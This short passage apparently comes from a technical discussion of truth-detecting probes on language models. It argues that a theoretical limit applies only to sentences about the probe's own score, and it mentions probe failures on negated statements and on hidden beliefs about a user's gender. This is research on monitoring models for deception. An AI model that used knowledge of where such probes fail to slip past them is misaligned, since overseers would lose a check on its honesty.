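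Even when a probe is meant to detect truth, the limit applies only to sentences that refer to the probe's own score. It doesn't explain why probes fail on negated statements or hidden beliefs about a user's gender. It holds equally for a difference of means, a logistic regression and a nonlinear probe, so it is no reason to prefer one of them.
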